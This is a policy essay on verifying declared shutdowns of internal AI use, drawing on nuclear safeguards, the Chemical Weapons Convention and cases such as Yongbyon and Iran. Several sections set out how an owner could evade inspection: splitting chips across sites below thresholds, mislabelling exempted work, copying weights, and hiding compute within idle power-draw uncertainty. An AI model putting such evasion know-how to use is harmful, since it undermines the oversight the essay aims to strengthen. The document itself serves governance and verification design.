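# Detecting hidden activity behind a declared shutdown: what nuclear, chemical and biological arms control offers for AI

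## How a public AI shutdown can leave internal use running, and three treaties that faced the same problem

A declared shutdown is a public statement that an activity has stopped. It may or may not list the sites and equipment it covers. In artificial intelligence (AI), the activity is running large models, such as those behind chatbots and coding assistants, and a company or a government could make the statement. Verification means finding out whether the statement is true. Arms control inspectors have done this for decades, and some of their worst failures came when declared sites passed inspection while undeclared work went on elsewhere.

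Outsiders can easily confirm that a company has ended public access to its AI models. The company closes its chat website, its phone app and its application programming interface (API), which other firms' software uses to send requests to the model. Anyone with an account can then see that requests fail. But nobody outside can check the company's claim that the models themselves are off. Its programmers may still use them to write code, a government agency may still reach them under a separate contract, and automated research may run through the night. These are all examples of internal use, which means running AI models inside the organisation or state that holds them, with no public access. A state can also order every company on its territory to close its products, while the state keeps the models for its own ministries and armed forces.

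Withdrawing public products also leaves their owner with spare machines. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, sketch how a company might disclose what it uses its computing for. In their example, a hypothetical company that has slowed its research uses 51% of its computing to serve customers. If such a company withdrew its products but kept its machines on, about half of its capacity would become free for internal work, so a public shutdown could increase internal use.

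### Training, inference and data centres

An AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Training sets these weights. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), written by the chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, describes the two stages of training for language models. In pretraining, the model learns to predict huge amounts of text. In reinforcement learning, it then attempts tasks such as solving science problems and writing code, and the developer's software strengthens the behaviour that scored well.

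Inference is running the finished model to do work. Every chatbot answer is inference, and so is every step an AI agent takes as it carries out a long task by itself. Inference can continue for years from the same file after training ends for good, so a promise to stop training does not restrict internal use. Training and inference also overlap. Reinforcement learning consists largely of inference, because the model has to produce attempts before they can be scored. A machine that appears to be answering questions may therefore be helping to train a successor.

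Both kinds of work run on AI chips, processors that do enormous numbers of multiplications at once. Each chip costs tens of thousands of dollars, according to *Our latest work*, a listing by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Data centres house thousands of these chips, with the power supply, cooling and cabling they need. The same chip can serve a customer in the morning and an employee in the afternoon without any change to the building. But chips are physical and expensive, so a verifier has something to count. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes Anthropic's view that computing is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research.

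### What models do before the public can use them

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an internal model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day because a sign error broke an argument in one and the other two depended on it (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems (TechSpot, *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*, 2026) and had not released it (Constantin, *OpenAI maths release*, 2026). Outsiders learned what the model could do because OpenAI chose to publish, and its public products would have looked the same if it had kept the manuscripts private.

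Work of this kind need not take much computing. In August 2026, OpenAI announced an earlier set of results, on long-open problems in mathematics and computer science, from an internal version of its next major model, Astra. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of generating the text that led to the solutions at roughly $2,000, based on the prices the company charges outside developers and excluding model training and manuscript preparation. A verifier who looks only for industrial quantities of inference could miss a small amount that produces something important.

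The other piece of evidence is an estimate in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that the company's model Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026. Campbell (2026) reported the figure in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. The share in February had been below 1%. In this measure, a model leads if it makes the more consequential decisions, such as which direction the research should take, instead of leaving them to people as a collaborating model does. The estimate rests on ratings by the company's own models, and people supervised the work. Even if the true share is much lower, a company that closed its public products but continued this work would still be building its next model, partly with the previous one.

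Outsiders cannot tell from public benchmarks, the standard tests of what models can do, how far AI is speeding up its own development, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). That takes evidence from inside the companies, which is hard to pass on even when a company cooperates. The nonprofit evaluator METR had unusually high access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help rival developers. The public got a headline figure, which Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) gives as development at around twice the speed of a year earlier, but has to take much of the reasoning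 behind it on trust.

No agreement in force requires a company or a state to halt internal use, and limits on the most advanced AI development are still proposals. Anthropic has argued, in a report that The Decoder covered, that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause such development. In September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading companies to coordinate a slowdown. In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies adopt common limits and that each stay within them until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. He would base the limits partly on pretraining loss, a score of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan welcomed the idea but listed drawbacks of this measure. A limit on pretraining loss would restrict which models a company builds next, but not how it uses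 the models it already has.

### Correctness and completeness

Suppose a company declares three data centres and says that all three have stopped running AI models. Inspectors visit and find the machines idle. This establishes the declaration's correctness (what the company declared is true) but not its completeness (the company declared everything it should have). The company could still be running models in a fourth data centre, or on chips rented from a cloud provider under another firm's name.

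The terms "correctness" and "completeness" come from nuclear safeguards, where inspectors have to verify both. To verify correctness, they check each item on the list they were given at its stated location. To verify completeness, they have to look for anything missing from that list, using other information such as trade records, satellite images or tips. The best result they can reach is that a serious search found nothing.

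Dean and Larsen's proposal faces both problems. Companies would log all their computing in a database, with separate entries for internal inference and for external inference, which serves customers. Dean and Larsen consider their baseline method too weak to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies a strong motive to cheat. They argue that further auditing could reduce the error to about 6%. Because each company fills in the database itself, someone also has to check that no machine is missing from it.

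### Three regimes for technologies with lawful uses

As with some earlier technologies, permitted and forbidden uses of AI rely on the same equipment. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares five security agreements for lessons that apply to AI. Three of them cover whole technologies across most of the world's states, and their inspection powers range from extensive to none.

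**Nuclear safeguards.** The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, bars its members from acquiring nuclear weapons, with an exception for the five that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Nuclear energy and research remain legal for all members. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) explains that the hardest step towards a bomb is obtaining uranium or plutonium fit for a weapon. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) therefore concentrate on tracking that material. Each member without nuclear weapons must conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the agency and give it a list of its nuclear material and facilities. Inspectors then measure the material, check the layout of the buildings against the plans and keep the facilities under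 surveillance.

These agreements formally cover all nuclear material in a state, declared or not, but in practice inspectors' access and information are limited to what the government has declared, according to Kerr and Nikitin (2017), in *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*. After the 1991 Gulf War exposed a weapons programme that Iraq had hidden from routine inspection, the IAEA's members drew up the model Additional Protocol of 1997 to address this weakness. The IAEA's explanatory page, *Additional Protocol*, says that safeguards had worked well on declared material but that the agency was poorly equipped to find undeclared material. A state that accepts the protocol reports on much more, from uranium mines to the manufacture and export of nuclear equipment. Inspectors may visit further locations at 24 hours' notice, or at two hours'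 notice for certain visits within declared facilities, and may swipe surfaces for traces of undeclared work.

The protocol is voluntary, and not every state with a safeguards agreement has one. On 30 June 2025, by the IAEA's count, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force, and 144 of them also had Additional Protocols. Of those 144, 138 had comprehensive agreements, while the other six, including the United States, have other types of agreement and can choose which parts of the protocol to accept. The United States and China, the two countries that lead in AI, are both among the treaty's five exceptions. At the end of 2024, 47 of the 188 states without nuclear arms had a comprehensive agreement but no protocol, and four had neither, according to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*.

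Even with wider access, inspectors cannot quickly establish whether a state has declared everything. For 2024, the IAEA evaluated 137 states with both agreements and concluded that all nuclear material had remained in peaceful activities in 75 of them. For another 61, it could conclude this only for the material they had declared.

The **Chemical Weapons Convention**, in force since 1997, bans developing, producing, stockpiling, transferring and using chemical weapons. Members must also destroy their stocks and eliminate the plants that made them, under international verification and within set time frames. Toxic chemicals remain lawful for purposes such as industry, medicine and research. Inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which has 193 member states according to Wasil and colleagues.

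OPCW inspectors routinely visit declared weapons sites and certain civilian chemical plants. If suspicions go beyond the declarations, any member can request a challenge inspection at a site in another member state, and that state has no right to refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council, a body of 41 member states, can block the request only if a three-quarters majority, or 31 members, votes against the inspection (Trapp 2019, *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*). On paper, this differs sharply from the nuclear case, because the right to look for undeclared work comes with membership and needs no optional protocol, and the treaty exempts no privileged group of states from its ban.

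The **Biological Weapons Convention**, in force since 1975, forbids its members to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological agents and toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. Vaccines, medical research and defence against disease remain lawful, though they often use the same organisms and fermenters as a weapons programme would. More than 180 states have joined, but the convention has no inspectorate like the IAEA or the OPCW and no formal verification process. Members exchange information voluntarily and take up suspicions through consultation. These measures failed to reveal a secret Soviet weapons programme, which defectors eventually exposed.

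| | Nuclear safeguards | Chemical Weapons Convention | Biological Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned | Nuclear weapons, for all members but five | Chemical weapons, for all members | Biological and toxin weapons, for all members |
| Still lawful | Nuclear energy and research | Toxic chemicals for industry, medicine and research | Vaccines, medical and protective research |
| Inspectors | IAEA | OPCW | None |
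| Access | Declared sites; further locations at short notice under an Additional Protocol | Declared sites; any site in a member state by challenge inspection | No right of access |
| States bound | 191 with safeguards agreements, 144 of them with Additional Protocols (June 2025) | 193 (2024) | More than 180 |

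## What the declaration must list, and above what size

An inspector visiting a data centre needs a written account to check it against. If a company has announced only that its models are off, a visit can hardly prove it wrong, because nobody knows which machines the announcement covered. The nuclear and chemical treaties require written declarations for a similar reason, and their negotiators had to decide what a declaration must list and how small an amount a member may leave out. The Biological Weapons Convention is a less useful model here because its reports are voluntary.

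### Nuclear accounts and the significant quantity

A state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement records its stock of nuclear material and what enters and leaves it, and inspectors compare these records with their own measurements. In its 2001 glossary, the IAEA described this accounting as the safeguards measure of fundamental importance, with seals and cameras in a supporting role. The records can expose a theft because material that leaves one container has to turn up somewhere else.

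Measurements are never exact, so the agency also had to decide how large a gap matters. Its unit is the significant quantity, the approximate amount of material at which it can no longer rule out that a state could make a bomb. The IAEA sets this at 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235). Both figures allow for losses in manufacture. The significant quantity determines how large a loss inspectors must be able to notice. It is not a reporting threshold, since states also report smaller amounts.

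Each material also has a detection deadline, based on the agency's estimate of how long a state would need to turn it into metal bomb parts if the state had already built and tested everything else. The detection goals below come from the 2001 glossary and applied to states where the agency had not yet concluded that there was no undeclared work.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Detection goal (2001) |
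|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium, separated from spent fuel | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium, unused | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | One month |
| Either material inside spent fuel | As above | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Uranium below 20% enrichment | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

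A well-prepared state with plutonium metal could finish its bomb parts in 7 to 10 days, between two monthly inspections. The agency now plans its inspections state by state, and its 2022 glossary defines detection time more loosely, as an estimate of the time available to catch a step towards a bomb.

The quantities also partly reflect what the IAEA can afford. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg of plutonium, half the IAEA's figure, because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. If the IAEA did the same, according to Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, inspectors would have to visit about twice as often, and the agency is chronically short of money. In the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, analysts from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, propose cutting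 the figures for plutonium and highly enriched uranium about eightfold, which would bring plutonium down to 1 kg.

### What the Additional Protocol added

Article 2 of the IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (1997) extends the declaration from the material itself to the industry and research around it. A state that accepts it reports, among other things:

- research on the nuclear fuel cycle that involves no nuclear material, if the state funds, authorises or controls it (for private research on the most sensitive steps, the state must make "every reasonable effort" to report);
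- every building on each nuclear site, with its use, a map and, where the use does not make them obvious, its contents;
- the scale of work wherever anyone carries out one of 15 listed activities, such as making rotor tubes for centrifuges or building hot cells, the shielded rooms for handling radioactive material;
- each export of listed equipment, every quarter, with its destination;
- general plans for the next ten years.

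The first declaration is due within 180 days, and updates follow by 15 May each year.

Research without nuclear material is on the list because engineers can bring a centrifuge to an advanced stage before any uranium goes into it, as the IAEA's *Guidelines and Format for Preparation and Submission of Declarations* (2004) explain. Even feasibility studies and computer simulations count if they serve the development of a listed process. AI research has a similar early stage, in which a team can work out better training methods with small models on a few chips. A list of large data centres would not include this work.

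The protocol also distinguishes closed-down facilities from decommissioned ones. At a closed-down facility, operations have stopped and the nuclear material has been removed, but the equipment is still there. At a decommissioned one, the operator has removed or disabled the equipment essential to its use. An AI company that has only switched its machines off has done less than either, since the chips and the weights are still in place. A useful declaration would state the condition of each site, because a room of idle chips needs very different checks from an empty one.

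### Chemical schedules and the purpose rule

Some ingredients of chemical weapons are also ordinary industrial goods. Thiodiglycol, a precursor of mustard gas, is also used in water-based inks, according to the OPCW's *Controlled Chemicals*. The Chemical Weapons Convention therefore separates what it bans from what plants have to report.

Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention defines chemical weapons by purpose. A toxic chemical or precursor is a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and the types and quantities fit that purpose. The permitted purposes are peaceful work, protection against chemical weapons, law enforcement, and military uses that do not depend on toxicity. The OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* calls this rule the "general purpose criterion". It has no minimum quantity, and it covers chemicals invented after governments signed the treaty.

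What must be declared under the Chemical Weapons Convention depends on the chemical and the amount. Schedule 1 contains chemicals with few or no peaceful uses, and no state may make or hold more than one tonne of them. Schedule 2 contains precursors and some agents that also have commercial uses. A plant must declare these above 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical, and routine inspections begin at ten times those amounts, according to the *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, the Federation of American Scientists' copy of the treaty text. For the widely used chemicals in Schedule 3, the *Threshold List of Chemicals under Schedule-3*, from India's national authority for the convention, gives thresholds of 30 tonnes a year for declaration and 200 tonnes for inspection. Plants that make only unlisted organic chemicals are also covered if they make more than 200 tonnes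 a year.

Declarations for Schedule 2 plants also give the purpose of each chemical and the amount the plant expects to make, process or consume in the coming year. The state must report any extra activity at least five days before it begins. When inspectors arrive, they therefore know what the plant should be doing.

The ban covers more than the lists do. A small workshop that makes a new, unlisted agent breaks the treaty but appears in no declaration. Negotiators accepted this because the alternative was to require a report from every user of a toxic chemical.

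### Chips, sites, weights and permitted uses

A treaty on internal AI use could copy this division. It could ban running models for any purpose outside a permitted list, and separately require reports on chips, sites, copies of model weights or permitted uses.

Chips are the closest equivalent to plutonium. Few factories can make them, and a chip that leaves one building has to turn up in another, so records can track them. A register of every chip, with its owner and location, would expose a company that left out a tenth of its machines, but only if someone else knew how many it had bought, and outsiders know this only in part. The register would not show what any chip was doing, and it would miss hardware outside its definition of a chip. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which compares eight proposals for AI agreements, covers only specialised AI chips and leaves open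 whether consumer graphics cards could also be used for a violation.

With a list of sites, inspectors know where to go and how much power and cooling to expect there. If the list covered every building, as the Additional Protocol does, it would also include the server room at the company's offices. But the list goes out of date when the owner moves machines, and it does not show who uses them. One data centre may hold the chips of several firms, and a company that rents all its computing may have no site to declare.

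The company's promise is to stop using copies of the weights. A declaration could give each copy a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file, and inspectors could confirm that a listed copy was in locked storage. But copying a file leaves the original unchanged, so accounting for the listed copies would not reveal an extra one. Changing a single weight also produces a new fingerprint for practically the same model. A list of weights therefore helps inspectors check that a declaration is correct, but is almost useless for checking that it is complete.

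An entry in a list of permitted uses might allow safety tests of one named model on 200 chips at one site until March. Inspectors could compare this with logs and power use, and would catch work in the wrong place or on the wrong scale. Mislabeled work would be harder to catch, because a safety test and a secret research project can both be inference on the same chips. Dean and Larsen's proposed database has the same weakness.

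A declaration would have to start with chips and the sites that hold them, because these are the only items a verifier can count. It can also list permitted uses, to limit what the chips that stay on may do, and fingerprints, to help the verifier check the model copies the company admits to having.

### Thresholds in the draft agreements

Published drafts mostly set limits on training, measured by the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring from 10²² upwards. It would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip, and 16 of these chips cost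 about $500,000 in 2025.

Koopmanschap and Barten collected the limits in this draft and in three others, by Al Ramiah and colleagues, Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre. Two of the drafts set hardware limits in operations per second. The table converts these limits to chips, assuming 10¹⁵ operations per second for one H100.

| Draft | Training: supervised above | Training: banned above | Hardware: supervised above | Hardware: banned above |
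|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²² | 10²⁴ | 16 H100s | No limit given |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | No limit given | 10²⁵ | No limit given | No limit given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ | 10¹⁷ per second (100 H100s) | 10¹⁹ per second (10,000 H100s) |
| Aguirre | 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ | 10¹⁸ per second (1,000 H100s) | 10²⁰ per second (100,000 H100s) |

The training limits, like a limit on pretraining loss, do not measure how much a company uses the models it already has. DeepSeek-R1, a large Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and that number stays the same however much its owner runs it. The draft by Scher and colleagues would ban training a new model with that much computation but allow the existing one to run, because they want to preserve access to current AI.

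Limits on hardware come closer, because the number of chips caps how much inference a site can do. But Scher and colleagues use hardware limits to police training. Their first task at a monitored site is to find out whether the chips are training a new model or running an existing one. If the company had declared a shutdown of internal use, both would be violations.

### How much work 100, 1,000 or 10,000 chips can do

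An AI counterpart to 8 kg of plutonium has to rest on what the chips can produce. DeepSeek, the developer of R1, published figures for one day of its own service in February 2025. Its models produced 168 billion tokens (word fragments) of output on an average of about 1,800 H800 chips, an export version of the H100 with slower links between chips. That is roughly 1,000 tokens per second from each chip, averaged over the day. The estimate below makes these assumptions:

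- Each H100-equivalent produces 1,000 tokens per second, whatever the size of the site. Small sites would probably do worse, because DeepSeek gains efficiency by spreading a model over many chips.
- Every chip runs day and night on internal work.
- A day's work by one person takes a model 1 million tokens, including its reasoning and failed attempts. One AI agent writing 35 tokens per second would produce that in eight hours.
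- The model does the work as well as the person would.
- The work needs no other computing. Much AI research does, since researchers have to test their ideas by training models.

At 1,000 tokens per second each, 100 chips process 8.6 billion tokens a day. At 1 million tokens per worker-equivalent, that is 8,600 worker-equivalents. The 1 million figure is the weakest assumption, so the last column uses 10 million instead. That column also fits a model that needs 1 million tokens but uses ten times as much computing per token as DeepSeek's.

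| H100-equivalents | Power | Tokens per day | Workers, at 1 million tokens each | Workers, at 10 million tokens each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.016 MW | 1.4 billion | 1,400 | 140 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 8.6 billion | 8,600 | 860 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 86 billion | 86,000 | 8,600 |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 860 billion | 860,000 | 86,000 |

These numbers are very rough. If the work takes 10 million tokens and the model also needs ten times as much compute per token, 100 chips replace only about 86 people.

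The best candidate for the significant quantity is probably 100 H100-equivalents. The IAEA bases its standard on what it cannot exclude, which is stricter than basing it on what it thinks likely. On the cautious figures in the last column, a site of this size does the work of 860 people, enough for a serious research programme, and fits into a 12-metre container. A threshold of 1,000 makes sense only if both unfavourable assumptions hold. A threshold of 10,000 would suit satellite detection, which becomes unreliable for sites below about that size, but a company could stay under it while running the equivalent of tens of thousands of staff.

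The objection to a threshold of 100 chips is the workload. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide above 0.1 MW, most of which may have nothing to do with advanced AI. One way to reduce the workload, based on the chemical treaty's two levels, would be to have owners declare 100 chips or more but begin routine inspections at 1,000, with occasional visits to smaller sites. Some important work, such as the mathematics that OpenAI's model produced for about $2,000, would still fall below any practical threshold.

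A limit for each site would also be easy to evade. Copies of a model can work independently, so an owner could put 90 chips in each of ten buildings and lose little performance. The Additional Protocol addresses a similar problem with unprocessed uranium. A state must report each location that holds more than 10 tonnes. It must also add up the amounts at locations that hold between 1 and 10 tonnes, and report the total if it exceeds 10 tonnes. An AI declaration could likewise count all the chips that one owner controls, including rented ones.

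A state that diverts 8 kg of plutonium has enough for a bomb, while the output of a hidden data centre grows every day it runs. A hundred chips running for 30 days do as much work as 3,000 chips running for one day, so the threshold should be measured in chip-days. There is also hardly any conversion time, because a machine that still has the weights on its disks could be running again within hours. On the cautious figures, 100 hidden chips could do about 26,000 days of human work between monthly inspections.

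The threshold would also need regular revision. The IAEA's uranium figures have not changed since 1980, but AI developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to lower thresholds, which would cover more sites and make each harder to find.

### What exemptions do to verification

After a total shutdown, any working AI chip is a violation, so inspectors only need to check whether chips are running. Once the rules allow some uses, inspectors also have to find out what each working chip is doing. Suppose a company with 10,000 chips may keep 5% of them running for safety tests. Those 500 chips are five significant quantities by the measure above, and on the cautious figures they could do the work of about 4,300 people.

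States do not have to declare nuclear research on medical applications, or basic research with no direct application. They do have to declare research on the safe operation of reactors and enrichment plants, because the IAEA considers safety inherent in developing these processes. The same holds for AI, because testing a model for dangerous abilities requires people to run it and try to get its best performance, and what they learn can help to build the next model. If a treaty allows safety tests, it should require the company to report them. Medical work is harder to separate in AI than in nuclear research, because a general-purpose model that helps to design a drug can also write code for its successor. An exemption for one specialised medical model would be much easier to check than an exemption for medical work.

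The Chemical Weapons Convention limits exemptions by quantity. A laboratory may make less than 100 grams of Schedule 1 chemicals a year for research or medicine without declaring anything. Protective work, such as testing gas masks and alarms, is also permitted but does not get this exemption. An AI treaty could cap safety tests at a fixed number of chips at named sites. Inspectors would still have trouble telling a test from other work, but they would know the maximum number of chips that could be falsely declared as running tests.

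Military exemptions weaken verification the most. A state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement may take nuclear material out of safeguards for a military use that the agreement does not forbid, such as submarine reactors. According to the IAEA, the state must first promise not to use the material for weapons, and it must agree with the agency on the period or circumstances in which safeguards will not apply and inspectors cannot check the material. An exemption would weaken verification more for AI, because a state's armed forces are among the most likely users of models that it claims to have shut down. With an unlimited military exemption, a government could move any model to a defence ministry's data centre and still comply. The Additional Protocol requires states to report the quantity, use and location of certain nuclear material even after the IAEA has exempted it from safeguards.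 If states had a similar duty for exempted chips, inspectors would at least know how many they could not check.

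## Checking that a declared site has stopped and stays stopped

Inspectors who find the machines idle at a declared data centre have confirmed the shutdown only for that day, because the owner could restart them the same evening. To cover the time between visits, inspectors can leave seals, cameras or meters, or one of them can stay on site. Nuclear and chemical inspectors have used these methods for decades, mostly with good results at the sites their hosts opened to them.

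### The freeze at Yongbyon

The closest nuclear precedent is the freeze that North Korea accepted in the Agreed Framework, which it signed with the United States in October 1994. At Yongbyon, its main nuclear centre, North Korea had a small working reactor and a plant for separating plutonium from the reactor's spent fuel. It was also building two much larger reactors. A discrepancy the IAEA found in 1992 had already led it to suspect that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it declared. Under the agreement, North Korea promised to freeze these facilities and later dismantle them. In return it would receive two modern power reactors, and 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until the first of them was running.

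The freeze covered five facilities: the small reactor, the separation plant, a fuel factory and the two unfinished reactors. IAEA inspectors sealed equipment, installed cameras and kept a team at Yongbyon until the end of 2002. A reactor is fairly easy to watch, because it gives off a lot of heat when it runs and its operators need heavy machinery to remove the fuel. The roughly 8,000 spent fuel rods that North Korea had unloaded in 1994 needed more care. They contained an estimated 25 to 30 kg of plutonium, more than three significant quantities. An American team packed them into steel canisters, which the inspectors sealed.

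For eight years the inspectors could confirm that the reactor was off, the rods were in place and nobody was working on the larger, unfinished reactors. But North Korea did not let them measure the plutonium in the rods or put monitoring equipment on the separation plant's waste tanks. Both would have helped to establish how much plutonium it had made before the freeze. The Agreed Framework let North Korea put off a full investigation until much of the first new reactor was built. So the inspectors knew that the five listed facilities were idle but little about the rest of the country.

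The dispute that ended the freeze concerned work outside those five facilities. In October 2002 James Kelly, an American envoy, told officials in Pyongyang that the United States had evidence of a secret programme to enrich uranium. Enriched uranium can be used to make a bomb without a reactor or spent fuel, so none of the seals could have revealed the programme. American officials said the North Koreans admitted to it at that meeting, but North Korea denied having admitted it. The freeze in the Agreed Framework did not cover any enrichment plant, although the agreement did commit North Korea to an earlier declaration in which both Koreas had renounced enrichment.

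The oil deliveries stopped in November. In December North Korea removed the seals, disabled the cameras and expelled the inspectors. It restarted the reactor about two months later, said in 2003 that it had extracted the plutonium from all the rods, and tested its first nuclear device in 2006. Outsiders continued to disagree about how far the enrichment work had progressed. In November 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists a hall at Yongbyon that, according to its engineers, held 2,000 centrifuges.

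The monitoring at Yongbyon confirmed the freeze while it lasted, and other governments knew within days when it ended. But seals could not force North Korea to keep its promise or reveal activity at an undeclared plant. Seals on a company's declared data centres would have the same limits and would give less warning of a restart. North Korea needed weeks to start its reactor and months to separate the plutonium, while a data centre could restart within hours.

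### Reactors and chemical plants that closed for good

In September 1997, Russia and the United States agreed not to restart the plutonium production reactors they had already shut down. The agreement covered 14 American and 10 Russian reactors, and each side could send monitors to the other's sites. Both governments already had far more plutonium than they needed for weapons, so neither had much reason to cheat. The agreement's success is therefore weak evidence of how well the same methods would work against an owner who badly wanted to restart.

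Three other Russian reactors were still making plutonium in 1997 because they also supplied heat and electricity to nearby cities. There was no shutdown to check, so Russia promised to keep the new plutonium out of weapons, and American monitors checked it in storage. The last of these reactors closed in 2010, after the United States had helped pay for other sources of heat. An AI shutdown with exemptions would also leave sites where some work has to continue, but a data centre produces no stock of material that monitors could check afterwards.

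The Chemical Weapons Convention describes in detail what closing a plant involves. A member had to stop production immediately and close each weapons plant within 90 days of joining. According to the convention's annex on verification, closure can include:

- disconnecting the production equipment from its controls and from water and power;
- disabling the protective equipment that workers need to run the process safely;
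- bolting metal plates over pipe ends, so that nobody can feed chemicals in or take products out;
- cutting road and rail access for heavy vehicles.

OPCW inspectors then returned to check that the plant stayed closed until its owner destroyed it or, with the OPCW's permission, converted it to peaceful use. Members declared 97 such plants, and the OPCW has confirmed the destruction or conversion of all of them. Converted plants had to stay open to inspectors for ten years after conversion. These measures also made a restart slow, because the owner would have had to rebuild part of the plant first, whereas a seal only reveals a restart.

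### Iran and the loss of continuity of knowledge

Inspectors measure a container of uranium once, seal it, and check only the seal on later visits. They use the term "continuity of knowledge" for an unbroken record, kept through seals, cameras or their own presence, of what has happened to an item since they last verified it. Once the record breaks, a new seal cannot show what happened during the gap.

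Iran has been the most serious current case since June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites for 12 days. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. Iran has not let IAEA inspectors back into any of the bombed facilities, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). It has also not said what happened to its highly enriched uranium. The IAEA estimates that Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60% when the bombing began, which is roughly ten significant quantities. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said in March 2026 that he believed a significant amount of Iran's most highly enriched uranium was in tunnels at Isfahan, but inspectors have not been able to check.

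Inspectors have never inspected the new enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. The IAEA planned to visit it the next day, but the bombing started that morning. In a confidential report of November 2026, seen by Reuters, the agency told its members that it knew neither the plant's exact location nor whether it contained nuclear material. Diplomats believe it is in the same tunnels. Inspectors therefore have no findings of their own to compare with Iran's declaration of the plant.

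Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reported that the United States, Britain, France and Germany told the IAEA's board that the agency had lacked continuity of knowledge of the uranium for a year and a half. They accused Iran of stonewalling and said there was no technical reason to keep inspectors out. In the previous quarter the agency had inspected only Bushehr, an undamaged power plant.

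If Iran reopens the sites, inspectors can find the uranium, weigh it and measure its enrichment. They would then have a new baseline, though they might never learn who had moved the uranium. Past activity is much harder to reconstruct. Iran cut back the IAEA's monitoring of its centrifuge workshops in 2021 and removed the cameras in 2022, and the agency has said it cannot restore its knowledge of how many centrifuges Iran made.

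If the cameras at a closed data centre fail for a week, inspectors can count the chips again and find them all in place, as with the uranium. But as with those workshops, they may not be able to tell what work was done, because the chips look the same whether or not they ran, and the owner could have copied the results and deleted the logs. On the cautious figures used earlier for the threshold, 10,000 chips could do about 600,000 days of human work in that week. A verifier would have to assume the worst about every gap or accept not knowing. It would therefore need at least two independent kinds of monitoring at each site, so that the failure of one does not leave a gap in the record.

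### Unplugging a data centre

The closest AI equivalent to closing a chemical plant is cutting the power in a way that inspectors can verify. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest unplugging a whole data centre or the chips in it, and checking that they are off by measuring power draw or using thermal imaging or cameras. This equipment already exists. Scher and Thiergart consider most of the other methods in their report years away from use, but note that physical access can often replace advanced technology.

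It is easier to check that a chip is off than that it is idle, because an idle chip still draws a varying amount of power. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured between 63 and 96 watts on an idle Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, depending on what it had been doing before. An owner could use that uncertainty to hide some work. For a chip with no permitted work, their formula limits hidden work to at most about 26% of capacity. That bound assumes the chip performs only the operations that use the least energy, which compute nothing useful. The bound falls to about 5% with the energy use they measured for part of a real language model.

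If 5% also held for newer chips, the owner of 10,000 idle H100s could hide the work of 500, five times the threshold proposed earlier. The figure would probably be lower at a site that has been idle for weeks, since the 96-watt reading came just after heavy work. Disconnecting the power cables removes the problem, because any current through the chips is then a violation.

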